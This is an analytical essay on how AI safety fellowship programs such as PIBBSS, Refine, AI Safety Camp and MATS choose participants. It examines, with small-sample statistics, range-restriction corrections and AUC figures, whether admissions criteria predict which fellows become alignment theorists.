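The organisers also found that, in five projects on the foundations of aligning machine-learning systems, success correlated strongly with the fellow's prior knowledge of machine learning. They decided to give that knowledge more weight in admissions for such projects. But if two or three of the five fellows had the knowledge, even a perfect match between knowledge and success would occur by chance one time in ten. The decision is still sensible, because someone who wants to explain deep learning needs to understand it, but it gives no reason to require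 machine-learning experience from a decision theorist.

### Why PIBBSS moved towards senior researchers

PIBBSS found that the 2022 fellows with little research experience had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure. It became less likely to accept people without graduate-level experience or the equivalent, though the organisers said this wasn't a large change of mind and they might still take some juniors. Their observations over 12 weeks are fair evidence that beginners need more help. They don't show that beginners are less likely to become theorists, because someone who struggles in a loosely structured summer may do well three years later.

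The average experience of PIBBSS fellows rose by about three years in 2023, which PIBBSS called "a particularly promising sign". The rise shows that the organisers attracted and selected more experienced applicants, but only the fellows' later work could show whether that was a good idea.

In the 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS wrote that greater seniority had "led to more sophisticated and complete research outputs". That may be true, but the program had changed in other ways too. The fellows spent three months together in London, they had a dedicated program director, and more of them worked on present-day AI systems, where experiments can often be finished in a summer. The year before, the organisers had partly credited better output to a new requirement that fellows submit three project reports. Comparing one cohort of 18 with another of 12 can't separate the effects of these changes.

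The organisers' view of academic habits also changed. In their first retrospective, in 2022, they complained that academic incentives led fellows to aim for papers when forum posts would have shared ideas sooner, and they planned to be more careful about admitting people with such conflicting incentives. In their third, two years later, they listed "more publication-ready research outputs" among the improvements. Perhaps they had learned to manage academics better, but an admissions committee could draw conflicting conclusions from the two retrospectives about whether to recruit professors.

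The move towards senior fellows therefore rested on impressions of how fellows did during the program. PIBBSS had another reason for it that doesn't depend on alumni outcomes. The program exists to bring in knowledge from other sciences, and a neuroscience postdoc has more of that knowledge than an undergraduate. Professors can also bring in other people. Liokumovich, for example, planned to direct his students towards projects in singular learning theory.

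In its appeal for donations, PIBBSS said its recruits, who range from "mid-PhD to Professor", were of a higher calibre than those of other programs. Kidd gave money but commented under the appeal that he hadn't examined the selection process and wasn't sure it was as good as it could be, given how hard MATS had found selection. He urged PIBBSS to publish the process and ask for criticism. He also thought it would be a mistake to give up speculative research for mainstream interpretability. After changing its name to Principles of Intelligence, PIBBSS advertised for researchers to reverse-engineer current AI systems, so at least its in-house work has moved in the direction he worried about.

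A program that selects theorists may turn some of them into experimentalists. PIBBSS wrote that it values experiments more than purely theoretical groups do, and it pairs people from theoretical backgrounds with machine-learning engineers. If we judged the program by how many alumni remain theorists, we would count a mathematician who moved to experiments as a failure, even though the program may have worked as intended.

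### Where PIBBSS alumni went

According to a copy of its homepage on another site, Principles of Intelligence has "73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". It has barely more alumni than that, so it seems to count nearly all of them as placed. That is easy when most fellows come from universities, since a postdoc who spends the summer on alignment and then returns to the same laboratory would count.

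Various pages by PIBBSS and others give some detail about individuals:

| Alumnus | Round | Project | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Probably 2022 | – | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Daniel Herrmann | 2022 | – | Assistant professor of philosophy |
| Kai Sandbrink | 2022 | Motivating artificial agents to explore safely | Paper at a cognitive science conference |
| Guillaume Corlouer | 2023 | How training behaves near singularities | PIBBSS affiliate, with a paper on lying in language models |
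| Ninell Oldenburg | 2023 | How artificial agents learn social norms | Paper at a conference on multi-agent systems |
| Eleni Angelou | 2023 | Problems in studying language models' behaviour | Fellow at GovAI in winter 2026 |
| Gabriel Weil | 2023 | Liability for AI catastrophes | Law professor, also at the Institute for Law & AI |
| Agustín Martínez Suñé | 2024 | Safety guarantees for AI agents | Postdoc at Oxford |
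| Yevgeny Liokumovich | 2024 | Singular learning theory | Planned to continue, with his students |

Kirchner came from neuroscience, and by 2023 he was mentoring PIBBSS fellows himself. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* credits him with work on using smaller models to supervise more capable ones and on auditing language models for hidden objectives. This work is mostly experimental. In Future of Life Institute's *Kai Sandbrink*, Sandbrink describes his project as training an agent to learn its own motivation for exploring safely, which is also closer to machine learning than to theory.

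The alumni in the table most likely to be theorists are Herrmann and Liokumovich, who both work in university departments. Herrmann says the fellowship still influences how he connects academic philosophy with AI safety. An analyst who sorted alumni by employer would probably record that he had returned to his discipline, and would have to read his papers to learn whether he had also become an alignment theorist. Similarly, Weil was an assistant professor of law before the fellowship and still is, but he now writes about AI risk and has joined PIBBSS's board. Placement figures don't capture changes of topic, which matter more than changes of job for people who already have academic careers.

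Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory in 2023. The donation appeal shows that the forecast of a 20% chance of outdoing everyone else in alignment was about him, and that it came from his mentor, Abram Demski, who knows the subject as well as almost anyone. If Demski was right, Soto may be the most promising theorist of all, but he isn't among the six alumni whose testimonials appear on the homepage.

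Gavin Leech, who has volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, commented that impressive newcomers to AI safety often entered the field through the program. If he is right, PIBBSS has produced several good researchers. But he was describing people who had impressed him, so his remark has the same survivorship bias as the MATS testimonials.

### Refine's search for original theorists

Refine, a program hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture, had a narrower aim. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted to produce people like Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, each with an agenda radically different from the others. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that the field needed many more conceptual approaches, but the available mentoring steered newcomers towards the few that existed. Shimi looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds". Five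 participants attended from August to October 2022, without individual mentors, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program.

A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi reported the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 against his original aim.

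He was otherwise pleased. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all the participants said the program had been more useful than what they would have done instead. He expected most or all of them to contribute to the field. His account is more informative because he judged the program strictly by its original aim, which few people who run fellowships do. But a few weeks is very little time to develop a new research agenda, and the participant who was still working on one could not yet have counted as a success.

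Looking back, Shimi thought a program like Refine should select hard for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. He thought most participants had done well on these overall, but that each had at least one to improve.

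The list is plausible, but evidence from five people who all missed the target can't support it, because there were no successes to compare them with. It is also unsurprising that all five had a weakness. If 70% of good applicants are strong on each trait, and the traits are independent, only 24% are strong on all four (0.7⁴), and a group of five has about a 25% chance of containing no such person.

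PIBBSS had a similar rule. In 2023 it let a few fellows work without a mentor if the organisers were excited about the project and had enough evidence that the person could work independently. PIBBSS thought this "essentially worked well". Both programs settled on independence as a criterion, which is mildly encouraging, but their organisers know many of the same people and could share a mistaken view.

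Shimi's lesson about recruitment is better supported, because he could see it in the applications without waiting for career outcomes. He had advertised on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists and rationalists, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that there was no way he was going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS had reached philosophers, physicists and brain scientists in 2022 but had done poorly with legal and political theorists, and an admissions rule can't select people who never hear of the program.

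Conjecture didn't plan another cohort. MATS and PIBBSS had grown in the meantime, and Shimi had come to doubt the aim of creating new researchers. He worried that it mostly leaves the next generation to answer the hardest question, which is what solving alignment would require. When a reader asked for statistics from MATS or other programs that train conceptual researchers, he knew of none.

### AI Safety Camp's 101 participants

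AI Safety Camp is larger and less selective. It puts people into project teams for a few weeks under a more experienced lead. One edition had 130 participants and 26 projects, which the camp described as ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation. The organisers commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to evaluate the camp, and Holton and Yagudin (2024) published the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. Yagudin and Leech, who run Arb, are alumni of the camp. They left the investigation to Holton, but the assessment names Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

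Only 24 of the 249 participants answered Arb's survey. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone else, that is 1.6% of all participants.

Holton therefore relied more on a second method. Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all took place online, and compared their publications before and after the camp. Not counting camp projects and their follow-ups, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have gone into AI safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, and he estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp.

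This design is much better than a survey, but using it to guide admissions would favor beginners. An experienced AI researcher who switched to safety because of the camp couldn't be one of the eight. A camp that wanted a higher score would turn such people away, while PIBBSS moved toward more experienced researchers based on what its fellows produced over a summer. Both approaches could suit their programs' aims, since beginners may gain more from a program and senior researchers may finish more during it.

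Arb's data could have shown whether earlier publications predict later ones, but Holton and Yagudin don't say how many of the people who had already published did so again after the camp. Of the 101 people, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety by the time of the study. Of those 48, 21 first published after the camp, and the other 27 had published before it or had published only work from the camp. So at least 74 people had no earlier publications, and between 21% and 28% of everyone without them went on to publish. Even a full comparison would not be specific to theorists, because the assessment doesn't separate theory from other research. Its three other examples of researchers the camp produced were at Apollo Research, Redwood Research and EleutherAI, all better known for experiments.

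One former participant, commenting on the Arb Research assessment, said the camp had mainly given them a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and less doubt about whether to go ahead. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of their cohort needed this, and thought those people should probably count for somewhat less, because independence and conviction are so valuable in research. If so, the applicants whose careers a program changes most may be less promising theorists than those who would have carried on alone. Another commenter had gone from the camp to MATS and then to independent research, so both programs could count that person as a success.

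A third objected to treating all the camps as one program, since their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton largely agreed. He trusted the data from the three online camps more because the early camps had met in person, at a time when few people outside a small circle had heard of AI safety.

### How much a cohort of 18 can show

The same problem would arise if PIBBSS combined its cohorts to make up for their small size. Suppose it traced all 18 fellows from 2023 and found that three had become theorists, a rate of 17%. That rate would have no sampling error as a description of those 18 people, but they would be a small sample for an admissions committee trying to predict the outcomes of future fellows chosen in the same way.

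The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly here and would run from slightly below zero to 34%. The Wilson interval is more reliable. It contains every true rate that is compatible with the result at the chosen level of confidence. For an observed share p among n people, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

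For 3 out of 18, the range is about 6% to 39%. A future cohort of 18 would contain one theorist on average at the lower end and seven at the upper end.

If none of the 18 had become theorists, the true rate could still be well above zero. If each fellow has a chance r of becoming a theorist, the chance that none of the 18 does is (1 − r)¹⁸. This falls to 5% when r is about 15%, so that is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For Refine's 0 out of 5, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 45%. Refine's result therefore doesn't quite rule out that the program could turn two in five participants into founders of new agendas, which would be an exceptionally good rate.

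Comparing cohorts is even harder. Suppose a more senior cohort of 18 produced six theorists instead of three. If seniority made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 44% of the time. The senior cohort would need to produce ten theorists for that probability to fall below 5% under Fisher's exact test.

One remedy is to pool the cohorts. The first three PIBBSS rounds had 50 fellows in total. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the 20 fellows from 2022 became a theorist, along with three of the 18 from 2023 and four of the 12 from 2024. The pooled rate would be 8 out of 50, or 16%, with an interval from about 8% to 29%, which is narrower than the interval for 2023 alone.

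But PIBBSS chose those 50 people under three different admission policies. If it now admits people as it did in 2024, the relevant figure is 4 out of 12, with an interval from 14% to 61%. The pooled figure looks more precise only because it is calculated as if all three policies led to the same rate, and the committee wanted to know whether they do. The earlier fellows have also had more time to become theorists or to give up.

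Pooling cohorts can even make a useless predictor look useful. Suppose an early cohort works mainly on theory and has 15 junior fellows and five senior ones. Six juniors and two seniors become theorists, which is 40% of each group. A later cohort works mainly on experiments, has five juniors and 15 seniors, and produces no theorists. Seniority makes no difference within either cohort, but in the pooled data 30% of juniors become theorists and only 10% of seniors do.

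An analyst can avoid this by comparing juniors with seniors inside each cohort and then combining the comparisons, but only if the cohorts contain both. At PIBBSS, the 2022 round is the most promising because the organisers mention that it included fellows with little research experience, and they admitted fewer of them afterwards. Four years have passed since then, and looking up 20 people would take a few days. The answer would probably still be unclear. If five of the 20 were juniors and five became theorists, there would be about a 19% chance that no junior became a theorist, even if seniority made no difference.

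## Application records matched to later results

PIBBSS is too small for most comparisons of this kind, but MATS has many more fellows and has kept their applications. Matching each application to the fellow's later results lets an analyst see what the admissions committee knew at the time and how the fellow did afterward. The matched records also include fellows who did badly, whom testimonials leave out. Of all the alumni evidence, these records come closest to showing how someone's chance of becoming a productive theorist varies with a predictor, but they exclude everyone MATS turned down.

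*MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis whose 2025 survey figures looked partly wrong, is the fullest public attempt to match applications to later results. It uses applications to five cohorts, 6.0 to 10.0. For the first four, it also uses mentor ratings of 370 fellows and a tracker of their papers. For three of those four, it adds reviewers' scores for research plans that fellows wrote during the program. MATS changed its admissions most for cohort 10.0, which had no later results when the analysis appeared in May 2026, so nobody can yet check the new method against how the fellows did.

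### The composite score

The new method relied on a composite score, which MATS built for the Empirical track. A language model graded each applicant's materials, and MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

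Mathematics therefore makes up 7% of the score. On the 0-to-4 scale, a perfect grade in mathematics adds 0.28 points, while a perfect grade in machine-learning engineering adds 0.70. A mathematician with a perfect research grade in a distant field loses 0.80 points through the multiplier, nearly three times what a perfect mathematics grade adds. This scoring would be a poor way to choose theorists, though it may be reasonable for experimentalists.

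MATS chose the composite weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* uses data on 480 people with complete grades to estimate which weights would best have predicted the applicants that streams ranked. The weight on mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell to zero. Much of the demand for mathematics probably came from interpretability streams. In *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor of whether those streams ranked an applicant, but it made little difference in streams on dangerous capabilities or on control and oversight. (The commentary describes the effect in control streams as strongly negative, but the table shows it as slightly positive.) The comparison covers only streams open to the Empirical track, so it excludes streams that take only theorists.

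*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures the score's accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The composite score predicted mentors' choices at admission with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 Empirical applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the stage where streams chose. The first figure is inflated because MATS used the score to decide who reached that stage, and mentors could not rank applicants they never saw. If mentors share a mistaken idea of what makes an applicant promising, a score that predicts their choices will reflect the same mistake.

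*How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the order in which each stream ranked its applicants. The correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Among streams that lean towards theory, it was 0.15 for Demski's, 0.25 for Richard Ngo's, zero for the one run by Murfet and Hoogland, and −0.52 for the Alignment Research Center's. The center ranked only six people, and two unrelated orderings of six people give a correlation at least that far from zero about 30% of the time, so the negative figure is weak evidence that the center wants the opposite of what the composite measures. Demski's stream ranked 13 applicants, which is still so few that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65.

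### How well applications predicted mentor ratings

For earlier cohorts, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* relates applications to the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the program. It reports variance explained, or R², which compares two ways of guessing each fellow's rating. One is to guess the cohort's average for everybody, and the other is to use the application. R² is the share of the squared error that the application removes:

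R² = 1 − (squared error using the application) / (squared error using the average).

For cohort 7.0, the predictors were the applicant's coding-test score, level of education and number of skills at each of three levels (familiar, applied and expert). For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they also included four scores from application reviewers, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The first three columns of numbers below come from that description and its results. The last two are standard calculations that assume the three skill counts entered the model separately.

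| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Variance explained | Expected from useless predictors | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | −1% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The text beside these results gives the variance explained as under 25%, but it was higher in two of the three cohorts. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* repeats the claim, then gives the figures of 34% and 26% in the next sentence. It also gives the first two sample sizes as 37 and 58 instead of 57 and 67. Most likely, "under 25%" came from an earlier study of cohort 8.0, which the text mentions, and nobody checked it against the new table.

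Oddly, the claim is about right once we allow for chance. Even random numbers explain some of the variance among the people to whom an analyst fits them. With k useless predictors and n fellows, R² averages k/(n − 1). The usual adjustment is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1),

and it leaves nothing in 7.0, 23% in 8.0 and 12% in 9.0. Useless predictors would match the fit in 8.0 well under 1% of the time, but they would match the fit in 9.0 about one time in ten.

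Even the unadjusted 26% would be of limited use to a committee. Half of the ratings in 9.0 were between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, so guessing the average for everyone would typically be off by about 1.1 points. Using the application would have reduced that error to about 0.95 points.

The result for 8.0 also depends on which fellows and predictors the analyst includes. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* fits a model to 86 fellows from that cohort without using the coding test or education as predictors. That model explains 20% of the variance instead of 34%.

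The same comparison contains what is probably the best evidence in the whole analysis that an application can predict anything. The reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variance in 8.0 and 18% in 9.0. After adjustment both figures are 12%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. A modest result that appears twice deserves more trust than a single high one. The skill counts, which a language model had extracted from résumés, explained 5% and 6%, about what random numbers would. This isn't a fair test of the 2026 composite, because nobody had run its full grading on the older applications. Still, the reviewers seem to have noticed something in the applications that mentors noticed later. (Some mentors may have seen the reviewers' scores when they chose their fellows and started out with a better opinion of those who scored well, which would make the agreement look stronger than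 it was.)

Part of the remaining 88% must be noise in the ratings. If half the variance in a mentor's ratings came from mood, strictness or luck, even the best application form could explain only the other half, and 12% would be about a quarter of what anyone could predict. The analysis doesn't report how closely two mentors agree about the same fellow, so we can't tell how much of the unexplained variance is due to the applications.

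Individual predictors are even less certain. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9.0, the nine fellows with a referee from an academic science or mathematics department outside AI were rated 0.52 points higher than everyone else, while the 40 with a referee from academic AI were rated 0.49 points lower. These gaps are weak evidence that a theory mentor should prefer people from mathematics and physics. A gap as large as the first would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The second is less likely to be chance, but it was one of seven comparisons, and if none of the seven predictors were useful, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Applicants without an AI referee may also have had to be better in other ways to get in.

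### What mentor ratings have in common

*Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies principal component analysis to mentors' four scores for each fellow: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the program's mission. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between fellows. That sum accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variance in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. It would account for about 25% if the four scores were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. The observed shares imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

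The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of a fellow influences all four scores. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. Fellows who are good at research may also know more about AI safety, or some mentors may give every fellow high scores on everything. Telling these apart would take several mentors rating the same fellow, or a comparison of fellows who had the same mentor.

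The ratings probably contain more than one kind of information, though. A second component accounted for 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort. The reason given in the text for not interpreting this component is that its share is only about 10 to 15%, which again contradicts a table on the same page. A share that steady across four cohorts is unlikely to be pure noise, but nobody has published which scores the component separates.

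The more serious problem for theorists is that none of the four scores that mentors give measures how well a fellow chooses questions or comes up with original ideas. A theory mentor who thinks a fellow is exceptionally good with definitions can record this only by raising scores for something else.

The mentor ratings are also only weakly correlated with the other results in the records. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these ratings and reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans of 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The correlation between the research-plan scores and whether a fellow went on to publish was between −0.03 and 0.08. One proposed explanation is that the newest scoring scheme rewards plans that would reduce AI risk rather than the ability to carry out research well. If so, choosing applicants who get better mentor ratings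 might not lead to better research plans.

### Publications and the time lag

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses the same kinds of predictors to separate fellows who published from those who didn't. It counts fellows under their latest cohort, so the 42 people listed for 6.0 are those who didn't go on to the extension. The last column is again calculated and rounded to the nearest 0.05.

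| Cohort | Fellows | Published | AUC | 95% interval | Typical AUC from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.75 |

An AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 would be respectable if it came from held-out data, meaning fellows whom the analyst had set aside and not used to fit the model. Here the model had already used the outcomes of the people it was "predicting". With nine predictors and 21 people, some combination will separate the published from the unpublished very well even if every predictor is a random number. The text concedes that held-out figures would be lower and calls the signal moderate. The last column suggests that there may be no signal at all. (The AUC for 8.0 is lower than useless predictors should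 produce, so that model was probably simpler than its description implies.)

The reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the model in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. People who have published before are probably more likely to publish again, but these data add little evidence for that. A proper test would be to fit the model to cohort 8.0 and then try it on cohort 9.0, which would take MATS very little effort.

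The number of publications depends heavily on how long ago fellows took part. Of the 33 fellows counted under 6.1, the extension of the summer 2024 cohort, 31 had published, compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0 (13 in the prediction table). The 9.0 fellows had less time to publish than the roughly six months given in the analysis, because their program started after mid-November 2025 and the analysis is dated 10 May 2026.

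Selection for the extension also contributes to the gap between 94% and 14%. For spring 2024, MATS took people on the basis of mentors' endorsements, independent funding and research plans, and they spent part of the extension turning their findings into publications. A fairer comparison puts each main program together with its extension:

| Main program and extension | Fellows | Published |
|---|---|---|
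| 6.0 and 6.1 | 75 | 57 (76%) |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 73 | 56 (77%) |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 96 | 57 (59%) |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) |

The share of fellows who have published seems to level off at about three-quarters, a year or more after the main program ends. Before then, a model of who has published mostly predicts who publishes quickly. The 12 people in 9.0 who already had a paper may have arrived with it half written or joined a project that was nearly finished. A committee that learned from them would favour similar applicants, few of whom are likely to be theorists.

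### The coding test

MATS used the same CodeSignal test for cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, so its results are the easiest to compare. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* sets its success at predicting who got in against its failure to predict how they did:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor rating | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
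| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Pooling the three correlations gives about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. So better coders among the fellows did not get noticeably better ratings. *MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

According to the analysis, the correlations with the four separate ratings were also small and inconsistent, which is fair for domain skill and research execution. But the correlation with mission alignment was negative every time (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), and if there were no relationship, the chance of a combined result that strong would be well under 1%. This might support Habryka's complaint that MATS was attracting people who were good at machine learning and less concerned about AI risk, but it could equally be a result of admissions. If strong coders could get in without much commitment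 to the mission, while weaker coders needed a lot of it, coding skill and commitment would be negatively related among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.

The same thing may have happened with the ratings as a whole, which would make the "paradox" much less paradoxical.

### Range restriction

Because only fellows have mentor ratings, these correlations are subject to range restriction: fellows' scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do. The simplest correction, known as Thorndike's Case 2 and set out in Quantargo's *range.correction*, is

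R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²).

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, s is the spread (standard deviation) of their scores, S is the spread among all applicants, and R is the correlation one would expect among all applicants. If r is 0.20 and the fellows' scores have half the applicants' spread, then S/s is 2 and

R = 0.40 / √(1 − 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.40 / 1.058 = 0.38.

The share of variance explained rises from 4% to 14% because scores vary more among applicants, not because the predictor is any better. The average difference in performance per point of score is the same in both groups, and so is the variation in performance among people with the same score.

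The formula assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line, that the scatter around that line is the same at every score, and that the program selected people on that score alone (Gross and Fleischman, *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*). The third assumption is the hardest to believe. Le and Schmidt (2006) write that selection in practice is almost always indirect, meaning it depends on something other than the predictor under study. MATS mentors looked at references, interviews and earlier research as well as code.

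Selecting on two skills together can greatly weaken the correlation between either skill and later performance among those admitted, as an invented example shows. Suppose coding skill and research judgement are unrelated among applicants, and each explains a quarter of the variance in later performance, with luck explaining the rest. Coding skill then has a correlation of 0.50 with performance. A program admits the 5.7% of applicants with the highest sum of the two skills, the same share who got offers from MATS for summer 2026. Among its fellows the correlation between coding skill and performance is only 0.13, because the weaker coders who got in tend to have better judgement. The formula that corrects for the fellows' narrower range of coding skill raises this only to 0.16, because their coding skill still has about three-quarters of its original spread.

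If coding skill had no effect on performance, judgement explained half the variance, and the program still added the two together, the correlation between coding skill and performance among fellows would be about −0.45. A useless test that carries a lot of weight in admissions should therefore have a clearly negative correlation with performance among the people admitted. A correlation near zero is closer to what happens when the test is useful and the committee gives it slightly too much weight. MATS's reviewers considered more than two things and didn't simply add them up, so we can't use this example to work out how useful the coding test was. But the data support giving the test less weight more strongly than they support dropping it.

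*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the most severe range restriction in the analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream and gave selected applicants a five-hour engineering test they had designed. Among the 87 who completed it, the correlation between the composite and the test score was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. They had already passed several rounds of selection and, according to the text, their composites varied little. If their composites had half the spread of the full pool's, and the correction formula applied, the interval among applicants would run from about −0.33 to 0.48. That would be compatible with a composite that predicts engineering ability fairly well or one that is negatively correlated with it.

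Research on hiring gives reason for caution about correcting low correlations upwards. For decades, psychologists put the correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, after correcting for range restriction and unreliable ratings. Sackett (2023) reports that reassessing those corrections lowers the correlation to 0.31, which reduces the share of variance explained from 26% to 10%.

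MATS could reduce the guesswork by publishing the spread of each predictor among applicants and among fellows. It could also admit a few people who do badly on one predictor and well on others. It has already tried something similar. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants whom MATS advanced to the final stage in summer 2026 because their coding scores were in the top 10%, regardless of their composite scores. Streams ranked five of them, so at most five could have become fellows this way, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Repeating the experiment over several cohorts would show whether coding skill can make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

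### What carries over to theorists

The analysis has no separate result for theory fellows, and none of its outcome measures distinguishes conceptual work from other work. A mentor rating of 8 could be for a proof or a well-run experiment, and the publication tracker counts a paper on decision theory the same as one on sparse autoencoders.

Theorists may also be under-represented in the samples. The model of mentor ratings for cohort 9.0 uses only 55 of the 93 fellows who had a rating, because it drops anyone missing information such as a coding score. Theorists have less reason than most fellows to take a coding test. If one in eight fellows in the cohort worked on theory, as in winter 2024–25, the 55 would include at most about seven theorists.

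The finding most likely to apply to theorists is that applications predict later results only weakly. Mentors of empirical research had coding tests, reviewers' scores and many comparable papers, yet the applications explained only perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the variance in their ratings. Theory mentors have less standardised information and work that is harder to judge, so there is little reason to expect them to predict better.

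The reviewers' scores might be partly useful for selecting theorists. Research independence is the most promising predictor so far, because it seemed to matter in both MATS 8.0 and 9.0 and because Shimi and PIBBSS also came to look for it in conceptual researchers. However, the MATS evidence comes mainly from experimentalists. Publication record is a riskier predictor, since theorists in slow fields have fewer papers.

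None of the weights within the technical score should be reused to select theorists. Even among empirical streams, mathematics ranged from the most important attribute to an irrelevant one. On the engineering test from Anthropic and OpenAI, applicants with higher mathematics grades did worse. The AUC for predicting an above-average result from those grades was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.46. A program that relied on such a test could easily reject the people theory mentors want.

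*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a newer test that is closer to what theorists do, in which applicants judge a hypothetical research direction. Streams ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on it, compared with 12% of those who fell below them. Scores had almost no correlation with the composite, so the test seems to measure something different. But it is for the Empirical track, and so far the only evidence for it is that mentors tended to choose people who did well on it. The ratings of the summer 2026 fellows will be the first chance to see whether it predicts anything after admission.

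MATS could repeat the analysis for theory streams alone, but the sample would be small. At ten theory fellows per cohort, four cohorts provide 40 people, enough for a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43 or more. For fellows in general, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only about 0.35 with later results, and detecting a correlation of that size takes about 62 people. With three cohorts a year, MATS would admit that many theory fellows in roughly two years. It would have to give every theory applicant the same review from the start, then wait for the fellows' work to mature.

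## Studies that include people who did not take part

More years of records on fellows would still leave out everyone who applied and got no offer. In summer 2026, this group included 651 of the 687 people who had chosen MATS's Theory track. Some of them will presumably become theorists anyway. If only 3% do, that would be about 20 people, slightly more than the 18 who would become theorists if half of the 36 people with offers did.

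No AI safety program seems to have looked for such people. *MATS fellow selection* and the alumni surveys don't follow them, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants, matched controls or a randomised trial. The programs that discussed what would have happened otherwise had simply asked their participants. The audit puts total spending on such programs at $70 million or more. Clay, who compiled the profiles of 647 fellows, was still looking for collaborators to study the question when he published *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

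### What a comparison group adds

Suppose 50% of the people a program admits become theorists, compared with 20% of those it turns down. The gap of 30 percentage points is the sum of two things:

gap = program effect + head start.

The head start is how much better the fellows would have done than the rejected applicants if nobody had attended. If it is 30 points, it explains the whole gap between the two groups, so the mentors are good judges and the fellowship adds nothing. If it is zero, the mentors chose no better than chance, and the whole gap is due to the fellowship. The head start could even be 40 points, if the fellowship puts some people off theory and so reduces the gap by 10 points.

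A comparison group narrows the possible answers to both questions, which a count of alumni can't do, but it doesn't settle either one by itself. To narrow them further, an analyst has to find attendees and non-attendees who are otherwise similar.

Rejected applicants are also worth studying on their own. None of them attended, so if those with mathematics degrees become theorists more often than the rest, the program can't be the reason. Their test scores and degrees also vary more than those of fellows, which reduces range restriction. The main drawback is that their outcomes show who succeeds without the program, and a different sort of person might succeed with it.

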